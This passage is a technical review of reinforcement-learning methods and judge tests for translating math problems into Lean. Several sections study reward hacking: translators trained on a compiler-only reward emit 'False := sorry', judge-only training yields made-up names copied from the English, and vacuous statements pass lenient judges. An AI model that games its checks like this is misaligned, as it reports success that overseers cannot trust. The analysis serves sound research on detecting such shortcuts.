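$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}(r_t + \gamma\,G_{t+1},\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max})$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Clipping keeps every return between 0 and 1, the range of a single reward. An output with two rounds has three steps: round one, round two and the final statement. In the table, γ = 0.9.

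| What happens | Rewards | G₁, G₂, G₃ | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first critique finds a real error, the revision fixes it, and the second critique approves | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71, 1.9, 1 |
| The first critique finds a real error, the revision fails, and the second critique approves anyway | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first critique rejects a good draft, and everything after it is right | 0, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 1.71, 1.9, 1 |

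For the first row, G₃ = 1, G₂ = clip(1 + 0.9 × 1) = clip(1.9) = 1, and G₁ = 1 by the same calculation. Without the clip, G₁ would be 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, while a translator that succeeded in a single round would get only 1.9. Unclipped returns therefore reward extra rounds even when one is enough.

The returns become advantages as in GRPO, except that the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every sampled output. If a group consists of the first two rows, the six returns are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.47. A return of 1 then gives an advantage of +0.71, and a return of 0 gives −1.41. The failed output has a positive advantage for its first round, where the critique was accurate, and a negative one afterwards. If only the final statement were rewarded, every step of the failed output would have an advantage of −1.

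The table also shows two weaknesses. In the third row, the false critique lowers the return by only a tenth of the maximum, because the return includes reward from the later success. Each round's return also covers both the draft and the critique, so a faulty first draft followed by an accurate critique receives the same return as a correct first draft. The return therefore provides little incentive to improve first drafts that a later round will repair.

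### Which parts of ReForm matter

*ReForm* reports the following ablations for its 8-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of outputs that compile and satisfy the judge.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
| No clipping | 84.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 26.7 |
| No critique reward | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
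| One-pass generation | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and PutnamBench is the better measure of performance on hard problems. On PutnamBench, a one-pass translator trained on the same data scored 40.8%, 16.5 points below the full method. The model trained to draft and revise scored 49.4% before reinforcement learning. The format and its examples therefore account for at least 8.6 of the 16.5 points, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 7.9.

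Clipping decides whether reinforcement learning helps at all. Without it, the model finished slightly below its own starting point on all four benchmarks.

The critique reward added 5.2 points on PutnamBench but left the scores on miniF2F and ProofNet identical to the decimal. Easy problems seldom need a second round, so a better critique has little to improve. The ProofNet result is also evidence against the concern that critiques become empty without their own reward. Empty critiques should have made the revisions worse and lowered the score, unless the revisions contributed little there anyway.

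Outputs grew from about 2,300 to 4,800 tokens over 400 training steps, although the reward has no length term. Extra rounds explain only a small part of this growth. The share of benchmark problems finished in one round fell from 86.3% to 70.6%, and a few outputs ran to four or five rounds, which none of the examples had done. But the average rose only from about 1.15 rounds to 1.34, so each round must also have become much longer. The ablation compares one reflective output with one output from a one-pass translator, although the reflective output takes more tokens to generate. A one-pass translator might gain some of the same advantage if it used the same number of tokens to generate extra samples.

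Qwen3-235B-A22B, the judge that produced these scores, also graded the critiques during training, and a version of it wrote the examples. This overlap could bias the scores in the translator's favor, although human graders gave similar marks to the translator's miniF2F and ProofNet outputs.

### Calling the compiler and the judges as tools

A model that criticizes its own draft can repeat the misunderstanding that produced it, and it cannot reliably tell whether a Mathlib name exists. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces self-criticism with feedback from two tools. Its translator, ATF-32B, pauses its output to submit a draft to one of them. The syntax tool returns Lean's error messages and their positions. The consistency tool returns a verdict and a short explanation from two language models, and the draft passes only if both accept it. After every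 change, the translator must call the syntax tool first. It may call the consistency tool only once the draft compiles, and it stops when a draft has passed both.

Every draft needs a compiler run, so speed matters. Guo and colleagues put 20 statements with the same imports into one Lean file, which cut the average time per statement from 6.2 seconds to 0.8.

Training starts from Qwen3-32B and uses no online reinforcement learning. In the first stage, Claude 4 Sonnet used the tools on about a tenth of 178,000 competition problems, and Guo and colleagues duplicated the examples that contained several revisions to reach 24,000 examples. Fine-tuning excludes the tools' replies from the loss, so the model learns to respond to them rather than make them up. The second stage applies expert iteration to the remaining problems, keeping successes with fewer than eight revisions and restarting each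 round of training from the original Qwen3-32B.

The resulting model sometimes made the same mistake several times in a row, so the last stage uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs. For the same problem x, the preferred output y_w needed at least three fewer revisions than the rejected output y_l. There are 10,000 pairs, and the loss for each is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

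where π_ref is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function, β = 0.1 and α = 0.3. Suppose training has made y_w 20 times more likely and y_l 20 times less likely. Each logarithm has size 3.0, so the bracket equals 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, up from 0.5 at the start. The bracket depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as y_l falls faster. The last term prevents this by rewarding the probability of y_w directly.

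Guo and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO because the model already failed so rarely. If it passed on 95% of attempts, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no failures and so give GRPO no training signal. A reward of 0 or 1 also scores quick and slow successes the same, whereas a DPO pair can rank one above the other.

On CombiBench, the share of single outputs that compiled and satisfied both judges was 42.4% after the first stage, 63.9% after expert iteration and 65.4% after DPO, so most of the improvement came from imitating successful outputs. The best earlier translator, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, which learned from reasoning that Claude wrote, reached 36.3%. The new translator scored 94.5% on FormalMATH-Lite and 89.8% on ProverBench, compared with 85.4% and 79.7% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B.

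### When the judge's verdict arrives during writing

Guo and colleagues also measured what each tool adds. These are single-output figures for CombiBench:

| Tools | Compiles | Compiles and satisfies the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| Syntax only | 86.7% | 41.7% |
| Syntax and consistency | 86.7% | 65.4% |

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, warn that a translator given only compiler messages often removes the error by dropping or trivializing a hypothesis. The table shows little sign of this. The judges accepted 47% of compiling outputs without tools and 48% with the syntax tool, so the repaired statements were about as good as the rest. On the other two benchmarks, the share was one or two points lower with the tool.

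The gain from the consistency tool is harder to interpret because the same pair of judges serves as both the tool and the test. A translator that revises until the judges approve will score well whether it has corrected its errors or produced a version whose errors they miss. In Guo and colleagues' own test, the pair accepted 5.8% of subtly altered statements. If every draft for a problem were unfaithful and the judges erred independently each time, the chance of at least one draft passing would be 1 − 0.942⁴, or 21%, for four drafts and 38% for eight. Real errors are not independent, since a judge that detects a missing hypothesis once will probably detect it again, but repeated submission can only raise the number of false passes.

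The pass rate of the consistency tool fell from 69.5% on the first attempt to 8.8% on the eighth, which is close enough to 5.8% that some late approvals are probably mistakes. Human experts accepted 49 of 100 CombiBench outputs, well below the judges' 65.4% but more than twice as many as for Goedel-Formalizer-V2.

A single approval is enough to end the process, as one of the printed examples shows. A ladies' club has 100 members, each of whom has had tea with exactly 56 others. The 50 members of the Board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club splits into two groups within which everyone has had tea with everyone else. ATF-32B's first draft contained a syntax error, Lean reported its position, and the translator fixed it. The next draft passed both tools:

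```
theorem my_favorite_theorem :
  ∀ (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 100)) [DecidableRel G.Adj],
  (∀ v : Fin 100, G.degree v = 56) →
  (∃ (S : Finset (Fin 100)), S.card = 50 ∧
    ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v) →
  ∃ (A B : Finset (Fin 100)), A ∪ B = Finset.univ ∧ A ∩ B = ∅ ∧
    (∀ u ∈ A, ∀ v ∈ A, G.Adj u v) ∧
    (∀ u ∈ B, ∀ v ∈ B, G.Adj u v) := by sorry
```

According to the judges' explanation, all elements match. But "for all u in S and all v in S" includes the case u = v, and in Mathlib a `SimpleGraph` never joins a point to itself. The hypothesis therefore requires each Board member to have had tea with herself, which the definition rules out. No graph satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true and a prover could prove it in a few lines. Adding the condition u ≠ v in three places would fix it. Guo and colleagues present this output as a success for their translator, next to three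 translations from other models that they mark as inconsistent.

This error is an ordinary slip that the judges missed, and nothing suggests that ATF-32B learned to make such errors to pass. However, expert iteration would have reinforced any similar slips in its translations of the training problems.

One remedy is to use one judge to guide revision and another to score the result, as Hirtz and colleagues do in Sage. Without any training, Sage prompts Qwen3.6-27B to translate in four stages and then revise for several rounds, using compiler messages and a detailed critique. A different judging procedure scores the final statements. On 300 Olympiad-level problems, at least one of four attempts passed for 73.3%, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2. Some of that difference reflects a newer underlying model, but the result suggests that a capable general model can gain from a revision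 loop without reinforcement learning.

When a question has no known answer, Sage usually states that a suitable object exists instead of guessing an answer and writing it into the theorem. Single-step translation by the same kind of model guessed on 70.9% of problems, compared with 2.7% for Sage. Hirtz and colleagues acknowledge that a prover can sometimes satisfy an existence statement trivially, so a theorem that avoids guessing can have less content.

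*FormalRx* (2026) criticizes existing judges for returning only "correct" or "incorrect", which does not show a translator what to fix. It trains a critic that also names the type of error, locates it and proposes a corrected statement. *AIProver* (2026), a system that writes both statements and proofs, uses a prompt instead of a trained critic. Once a statement compiles and passes a content check, the program returns it beside the original theorem and asks the model to compare them clause by clause. Under the prompt's instructions, a statement written to defeat a check counts as wrong.

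Meituan has since added reinforcement learning to the tool-based approach. Training of its 560-billion-parameter model, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), began with statements generated by ATF-32B, then alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on outputs that include tool calls. Training on such long outputs is unstable, partly because the program that generates text and the program that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The training algorithm excludes tokens, or whole outputs, for which these probabilities differ too much.

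With eight attempts per problem, tools raised this model's score from 83.0% to 97.0% on CombiBench and from 89.9% to 98.1% on PutnamBench. As in the earlier work, the judge that scores the outputs is also the tool that the translator uses. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model that Meituan tested without special training for translation, scored 92.0% and 93.5%, higher than the Meituan model scored without tools.

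In the same comparison, ATF-32B scored 70.0% on CombiBench, below Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B at 73.0%. In Guo and colleagues' paper, also with eight attempts, ATF-32B had scored 92.2% and Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B 70.6%. ATF-32B's score fell by 22 points while the other model's changed little, most likely because Meituan ran ATF-32B without its tools in the later test. If so, much of its original lead came from consulting the judges while writing.

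## Experiments that remove or replace part of the reward

The great-circles tautology shows that a shortcut can exist, but not that training will find it. Huang and colleagues tested this by training translators on half of their reward, once with only the compiler check and once with only the consistency judge. They compared the results with the full reward on ProofNet's 371 problems:

| Reward during training | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
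|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

The translator with the highest compile rate of the three writes statements that never match the problem, and the one that scores highest with the judge produced only one compiling statement in 371 attempts. Both are worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any training, which passed both tests on 1.6% of the problems.

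### Training on the compiler check alone

With only the compiler in the reward, the model learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. For an exercise in complex analysis it produced:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

In Lean, `False` is a claim that can never be true. The compiler accepts a theorem that claims `False` because the statement has no variables, types or library names to get wrong, and `sorry` stands in for the impossible proof. The theorem's name still refers to the exercise, but the name doesn't affect what the theorem claims.

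Huang and colleagues do not show outputs from the middle of training, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests how the model got there. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a compiling statement for 20.9% of miniF2F problems and 2.4% of ProofNet problems. A statement fails if any of its library names is wrong. If the model gets each name right 80% of the time, a statement with ten names compiles about 11% of the time, and a statement with one name compiles 80% of the time. When only one statement in a group of four compiles, it therefore tends to be short and simple, and it receives an advantage of +1.73. The training prompt also includes a trivial statement that compiles, `1+1=2`, as a sample of the format.

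A trivial statement is rewarded on all 859 problems, while a faithful translation is rewarded only on its own problem, so the updates from different problems all push the model toward the same trivial output. Once three of the four outputs in a group are trivial, a genuine attempt that fails to compile gets an advantage of −1.73, three times as large in magnitude as when only one output in the group succeeds. When all four outputs are `False`, the advantages are zero and training stops changing the model. There was also no KL penalty to pull the model back.

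### Training on the judge alone

Without the compiler check, the model learned to put the wording of the problem into its answer. The printed example ends like this:

```
holomorphic_open_omega f Ω → Re_constant f → Constant f := sorry
```

The arrows are Lean notation, but Mathlib has no `holomorphic_open_omega` or `Re_constant`. They are phrases from the exercise, joined into single words.

A genuine attempt has to express "holomorphic on an open set" through Mathlib's definitions, and the judge may reject it over any choice of type or domain. A copy, which uses a made-up name that repeats the English, gives the judge fewer reasons to reject it, and without the compiler the made-up name isn't penalized. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of genuine attempts and 75% of copies. In a group with two of each, the expected average reward is 0.575, so copies tend to score above the average and genuine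 attempts below it, and GRPO makes copies more common. Unlike the other process, this one does not stop by itself, because the judge still rejects a quarter of the copies and most groups therefore have unequal rewards.

The judge is prompted to check whether the conditions and conclusions match, and in a loose sense they do. It is not prompted to check whether the names exist, because the compiler does that in the full reward. The judge-only result is therefore mainly evidence that the reward lacks this check, and gives little information about how often the judge misreads valid Lean.

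### What the ablation leaves open

The translator failed the other test completely whichever shortcut it learned, which is good evidence that this setup needs both checks. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but a difference between 0% and 26% is too large to come from sampling noise in the test. They write that the model learns each shortcut "quickly" but don't give the number of steps. If they kept their usual settings, learning each one took at most three passes over 859 problems.

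Huang and colleagues name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point for all three translators, but the full-reward figures of 35.58% and 26.15% are identical to those they report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The full-reward translator may therefore have started from a better model, which could explain some of its 26.15% but not the collapse of the other two.

Removing a check cannot reveal whether a translator trained on both finds subtler shortcuts. The 26.15% is itself a count of outputs that the compiler and a judge accepted, so an unfaithful statement that passes both adds to it. The output that Huang and colleagues print for the full reward shows why this matters. The exercise is to prove that a holomorphic function f with constant imaginary part is constant. The translation expresses the condition on the imaginary part like this:

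```
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (w : ℂ), f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w)
```

This holds for every function, because equal numbers have equal imaginary parts. The holomorphy hypothesis requires every set U of complex numbers to be open. A single point is not open, so no function satisfies the hypothesis and the theorem is vacuously true. Huang and colleagues do not state whether this output passed the two checks. The output looks much more like a translation than `False` does, and a reader has to work through the quantifiers to see that it is wrong.

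With the full reward, the judge accepted 57.14% of the outputs, but only 26.15% of all outputs were both accepted and compiled. The other 115 accepted statements failed to compile. Each would earn a point under the sum that Yu and colleagues use, but zero if the verdicts were multiplied.

### Compiler-only training without a collapse

Training with only a compilation reward does not always lead a model to output `False`. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Lean*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on about 580,000 pairs and then trained it with PPO under four rewards, separately and together. One reward is for compiling, and another is for back-translation similarity, like Shebzukhov's. The other two compare the output with a reference translation, one by shared terms and the other by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one into the other. "Correct" in the table means that the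 statement compiled and a language model accepted its back-translation.

| Reward | Lean Workbook: compiles | Lean Workbook: correct | ProofNet: compiles | ProofNet: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 15.9% | 14.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Compiling | 19.3% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 14.3% |
| Back-translation similarity | 17.3% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Shared terms | 20.1% | 18.5% | 15.6% | 14.8% |
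| Edit distance | 24.9% | 24.6% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| All four | 28.3% | 26.6% | 23.1% | 19.2% |

The compiling reward raised both the compile rate and the share of correct statements, but it raised the compile rate more. On Lean Workbook, the gains were 3.4 and 0.9 points. The gap between the two measures roughly tripled, from 1.2 to 3.7 points on Lean Workbook and from 1.4 to 4.6 on ProofNet. This is a mild version of what happened to Huang and colleagues' translator. However, the Lean Workbook test has only 500 problems, so the 0.9-point gain is four or five statements.

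Several differences could explain why the model did not collapse. It could already translate, so genuine translations earned some reward from the start. The reward came from a second neural network trained to predict which of two outputs compiles, and its predictions were right about 80% of the time. A network trained on ordinary translations may not give `False` the top score that the real compiler would.

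Fang and colleagues also used a KL penalty with weight 0.05. If the fine-tuned model writes a particular trivial statement with probability p, a model that always writes it has a divergence of log(1/p) and a penalty of 0.05 × log(1/p). The reward is 0 or 1 and 15.9% of outputs compile at the start, so always writing that statement raises the average reward by at most 0.84. This gain exceeds the penalty only if p is above roughly 1 in 20 million. Fine-tuning on real pairs lowers p, and the penalty makes it harder for training to raise it again. Fang and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time in the compiler-only run, so their experiment does not show which of them prevented the collapse.

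### Partial credit in related tasks

Work on program verification and theorem proving provides further examples of the effects of rewarding partial success. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The reward gave partial credit to code that built but did not verify, and in the logged samples the model drifted toward templates that build. The samples covered only five prompts per checkpoint, so they are weak evidence of how common this behavior was.

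Partial credit can, however, give GRPO something to learn from when no output in a group succeeds completely. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which translates program specifications, no output passed every stage in 37% of groups for a 27-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Rewarding intermediate stages restored a training signal in more than 86% of those groups, but it required extra rules to avoid rewarding shortcuts, such as declaring an axiom or using `sorry` where a proof belongs. *SpecRL* similarly gives zero to outputs that add unproved assumptions or change the program they are supposed to describe.

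*GAR* (2025) trains a theorem prover that can revise its own work, and penalizes it for changing the statement it is supposed to prove. In an experiment without the penalty, the prover simplified the statements, and by the fourth training step it had altered 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, it still altered some statements, but the figure stayed below 40%.

### Replacing the judge with a weaker one

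Huang and colleagues also kept both checks and changed only the judge, from DeepSeek-V3 to the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the translators on 1,000 problems from university textbooks. When a translator had several attempts, they sent the judge only its first output that compiled.

| Training judge | Attempts | Compiles | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 18.6% | 9.6% |
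| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 28.5% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 79.8% | 31.3% |

With the smaller judge, the translator's outputs compiled more often, but a smaller share of the compiling outputs passed (41% instead of 52% with one attempt, and 39% instead of 50% with sixteen). This would be expected if the smaller judge is worse at telling good translations from bad ones. A judge that accepted everything would reduce the product reward to the compiler check alone, so a less selective judge should move the translator partway toward the results of training with only that check.

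With 1,000 problems, the change in compile rate is much larger than the sampling error, but the differences of about two points in the last column are not. Huang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 is the better training judge, but this conclusion holds with sixteen attempts and not with one.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored the results in this table. If the translator trained with this judge had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its compiling outputs should have passed unusually often. They passed less often than those of the translator trained with DeepSeek-V3, which is evidence against strong gaming of the smaller judge in a training run this short. Weaker gaming is still possible, since a loss of accuracy could have outweighed its effect on the pass rate.

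### Replacing the judge with a similarity score

Shebzukhov's cycle-consistency reward replaces both checks with the similarity between a problem and its back-translation. Shebzukhov fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 75,000 pairs from FineLeanCorpus, a public collection, and then ran GRPO on 7,700 problems. Average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on held-out FineLeanCorpus problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench. A 9-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.585 on the held-out problems and 0.548 on PutnamBench, so by this measure reinforcement learning helped more than using a model over four times as large.

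However, the test score is the training reward itself, computed by the same frozen back-translator. If training teaches the translator to write text that this back-translator handles well, both training and test scores rise even if the Lean is no better. The back-translator's verbatim copies of the original problem are an extreme example. Shebzukhov considers the PutnamBench gain more trustworthy, because training produced a cluster of FineLeanCorpus scores above 0.8, a range that fine-tuning had barely reached. But the PutnamBench score depends on the same back-translator. The study also gives no compile rates, so some of the high-scoring outputs may not be valid Lean.

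Shebzukhov argues that reinforcement learning did little harm to the translations because the prediction loss on reference translations rose by only 0.011 per token. This loss measures how well the model continues a reference text, so it can miss a shortcut that starts with the first token. If the model begins a shortcut nine times out of ten, but continues normally whenever it is given the start of a proper translation, the loss on the first token rises by log 10, or about 2.3. Averaged over a statement of 200 tokens, that is about 0.012 per token. The small observed rise therefore doesn't rule out such a shortcut, though it doesn't show that one occurred.

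Similarity can still be a useful reward. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the back-translation reward alone raised the share of correct statements from 14.7% to 16.8% on Lean Workbook and from 9.8% to 15.3% on ProofNet. To count as correct, a statement had to compile and pass a language model's comparison of meanings, so these gains are better evidence of improvement than a higher similarity score. Using edit distance as the reward produced larger gains on both sets, but it requires a reference translation for every problem.

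*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (Sorg, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, combines the compiler check with measures of meaning in one reward. Where a reference translation exists, the measure is the equivalence test BEq or its variant BEq+. Otherwise it is embedding similarity, which needs no paired data. Like Huang and colleagues, Sorg reports that rewarding compilation alone produces vacuous statements. Sorg trains with GRPO and uses a KL penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs.

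Sorg tested on *RLMEval*, a benchmark of research-level theorems from Lean projects by Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), and on 71 hand-picked problems from Con-NF, a collection of statements from advanced mathematics. The best model raised the share of problems with a compiling statement from 17.29% to 26.01% with one attempt, and from 76.41% to 85.46% with fifty. Sorg describes the gains in BEq and BEq+ as modest. These equivalence tests reject some faithful statements, so they may understate the improvement in meaning. Even so, compilation improved more than meaning, as in Fang and colleagues' compiler-only run, although Sorg's reward included both.

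## Tests of the consistency judges

A consistency judge can accept an unfaithful statement or reject a faithful one. Several groups have measured both error rates on pairs of English and Lean statements whose correct verdict is known. The same judge can score very well on one test and poorly on another, and much of the difference seems to depend on where the unfaithful statements came from.

### Statements altered on purpose

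The easiest way to produce an unfaithful statement is to alter a faithful one. Huang and colleagues used the reference translations in miniF2F and ProofNet as correct items, and made incorrect ones by prompting a language model to add, remove or change a condition or conclusion.

| Judge | miniF2F: correct accepted | miniF2F: altered rejected | ProofNet: correct accepted | ProofNet: altered rejected |
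|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 98.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.3% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 79.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the main judge during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the finished translators. All three models did worse on ProofNet's university mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 6.5% of the altered ProofNet statements, but it rejected 23% of the reference translations.

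These rates are for single statements, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of statements judged. Suppose a translator writes eight candidates for a problem, all unfaithful, and the judge errs independently on each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then rejects all eight with probability 0.922⁸ = 52% on miniF2F and 0.797⁸ = 16% on ProofNet. Searching the eight ProofNet candidates for one that this judge accepts would therefore yield a wrong translation about five times in six. For this reason, Huang and colleagues send the judge only the first candidate that compiles.

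For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 89% and 59%. Training uses groups of four. If all four outputs for a ProofNet problem compiled but were unfaithful, the judge would reject all of them 76% of the time (0.935⁴), so about a quarter of such groups would contain at least one false success. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is pessimistic here, as it was for ATF-32B's repeated submissions. In the extreme case, the judge gives all four outputs the same verdict and wrongly accepts them 6.5% of the time. GRPO then gets no training signal from the group, so it does not reinforce the error. Inconsistent judging within a group is therefore worse for training than a consistent mistake.

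### Requiring two judges to agree

Guo and colleagues built a harder test to choose the consistency tool for ATF-32B. For each of 800 problems with a valid Lean statement, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four altered versions that compile but change the meaning. They write in the main text that the altered versions share more than 95% of their characters with the original, but in the appendix they write that they discarded versions above this threshold, so the size of the changes is unclear.

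| Judge | Altered statements accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Both must accept | 5.8% | 40.3% |

Qwen3-32B accepted 70% of the altered statements that QwQ-32B accepted. Both models accepted an altered statement seven times as often as they would have if their errors were independent (0.083 × 0.095 = 0.8%). The two models come from the same developer, which may explain part of the overlap.

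Adding the second judge brings only a modest benefit once the additional rejections of correct statements are counted. A correct statement was about eight times as likely as an altered one to pass either judge alone, and about ten times as likely to pass both. Requiring both judges to agree rejects 40% of correct statements. This is tolerable for ATF-32B, which can revise and resubmit, but the same rule in a GRPO reward would withhold credit from 40% of faithful translations.

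Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. When Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini rejected only 17 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

### Judging a translation part by part

Yu and colleagues tried to improve the judge by giving it smaller questions. Their method, LeanScorer, first has a language model list the premises and conclusions of the English problem without solving it. The example in the prompt is a problem about two sequences, with four premises (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2, a recurrence for a_n, and the definition b_n = a_{n+1} − a_n) and one conclusion, that b_n is arithmetic.

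A second model call compares each part with the Lean code and assigns one of three ratings. "Perfectly Match" means the code states the part correctly. "Minor Inconsistency" covers equivalent mathematics expressed differently and small omissions, such as a function's domain. "Major Inconsistency" covers a missing condition or a different mathematical claim.

The program combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. A statement scores 1 if every part matches perfectly and 0 if any part has a major inconsistency. For minor inconsistencies, the program computes a weight by multiplying the share of perfect matches by 0.9 if there is one minor inconsistency, or by 1 − 0.2m if there are m ≥ 2. With five parts, the weight is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for one minor inconsistency and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for two. A Sugeno fuzzy integral, a technique for combining several criteria, turns these weights and the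 ratings into the final score. In the test, a statement needed a score of 0.6 to pass.

The test used human-labelled problems from Gaokao-Formal and kept some wrong translations by language models. It used DeepSeek-V3 for every role. Precision is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

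| Method | Precision | Recall | Wrong statements accepted per 100 faithful ones in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 73% | 100% | 37 |
| Back-translation and comparison | 93% | 50% | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 6 |

The same underlying model falsely accepted about a sixth as many translations when it had to check each part. But a list of parts drawn from the English problem exposes missing conditions better than extra ones. In the circular translation of the arithmetic-sequence problem, the hypothesis `ha` matches nothing on the list, so the model would have to notice it while rating another part.

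The plain judge's result is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V3's success on altered statements. If the judge had accepted only 6.5% of the wrong translations, 37 false acceptances would require about 570 wrong statements for every 100 faithful ones. Yu and colleagues mention only "some" wrong ones, so the judge probably accepted a far larger share of them. Their training reward also uses a plain verdict, but they evaluate the finished translator with LeanScorer, which makes their evaluation stricter than their training.

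### Errors that translators made themselves

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CriticLean*, tested judges on a larger set of real mistakes. Their benchmark has 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations of competition problems, drawn from a public collection. DeepSeek-R1 first gave a verdict with reasons on each statement that compiled, and human reviewers then checked it. Four of the judges they tested also appear in the tests with altered statements, which allows a comparison:

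| Judge | Altered statements accepted | Incorrect translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% (miniF2F), 20.3% (ProofNet) | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% (miniF2F), 9.2% (ProofNet) | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 24.8% |

Every judge accepted at least twice as many real errors. The prompts and problems differ between the tests, and some judges also accepted more correct statements. QwQ-32B accepted 94% of those here, compared with 68% in Guo and colleagues' test. But general leniency does not explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It accepted nearly the same share of correct statements here as on miniF2F (90% and 87%), but it accepted 68% of wrong ones here, compared with 8% on miniF2F.

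A likely reason is that a model asked to alter a statement makes changes it can describe, such as dropping a condition, and another model can find those. Translators' own errors often depend on Lean's conventions, such as rounding 1/3 to 0, and the faulty line can look like a literal translation of the English.

The table may understate how often the judges would accept incorrect translations in training, because 50 of the 250 incorrect translations do not compile and a training reward would reject those anyway. The best judge in the test, Gemini-2.5-Pro, accepted 43 of the 250, or 17.2%. If all 43 compile, it accepted 21.5% of the 200 incorrect translations that compile.

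Peng and colleagues also trained their own judges with GRPO on 4,000 labelled examples. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the expert label and the answer had the required format, and 0 otherwise. Training made both Qwen3-32B and the older Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct stricter but changed their accuracy little. Qwen3-32B accepted 14.4% of incorrect translations after training, down from 24.8%, but rejected 11.6% of correct ones, up from 4.0%. Its overall accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.0%, a difference of seven items. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, false acceptances fell from 45.6% to 16.4%, but false rejections rose from 8.4% to 39.6%, so accuracy dropped by one point.

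### When the human-written statement is wrong

Tests that use benchmark translations as correct examples depend on those translations being faithful. *ReForm* checked their faithfulness while building ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 items from miniF2F and ProofNet. Two experts labelled each statement independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. They found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's.

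In one ProofNet exercise, a is a root of a polynomial with constant term √11, and the task is to show that a is algebraic of degree at most 80. The Lean version has 11 instead of √11 and requires a degree below 80. In other cases, whether a statement counts as wrong depends on the annotators' standard. The team counted a miniF2F statement as wrong if it included an answer that the English problem did not give. Differences in standards may explain why Ospanov and colleagues' count for miniF2F was so much higher.

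If Huang and colleagues used the same ProofNet statements, these error rates mean that only 61.5% of their "correct" items were faithful, yet DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.8%. Even if it accepted every faithful item, the other 15.3 points must have been unfaithful ones, or about 40% of all the unfaithful items. The same calculation for miniF2F gives at least 30%. The judge rejected 93.5% of deliberate alterations, so it would have been much worse at catching the errors that human experts had made. Some of its apparent false rejections were probably right.

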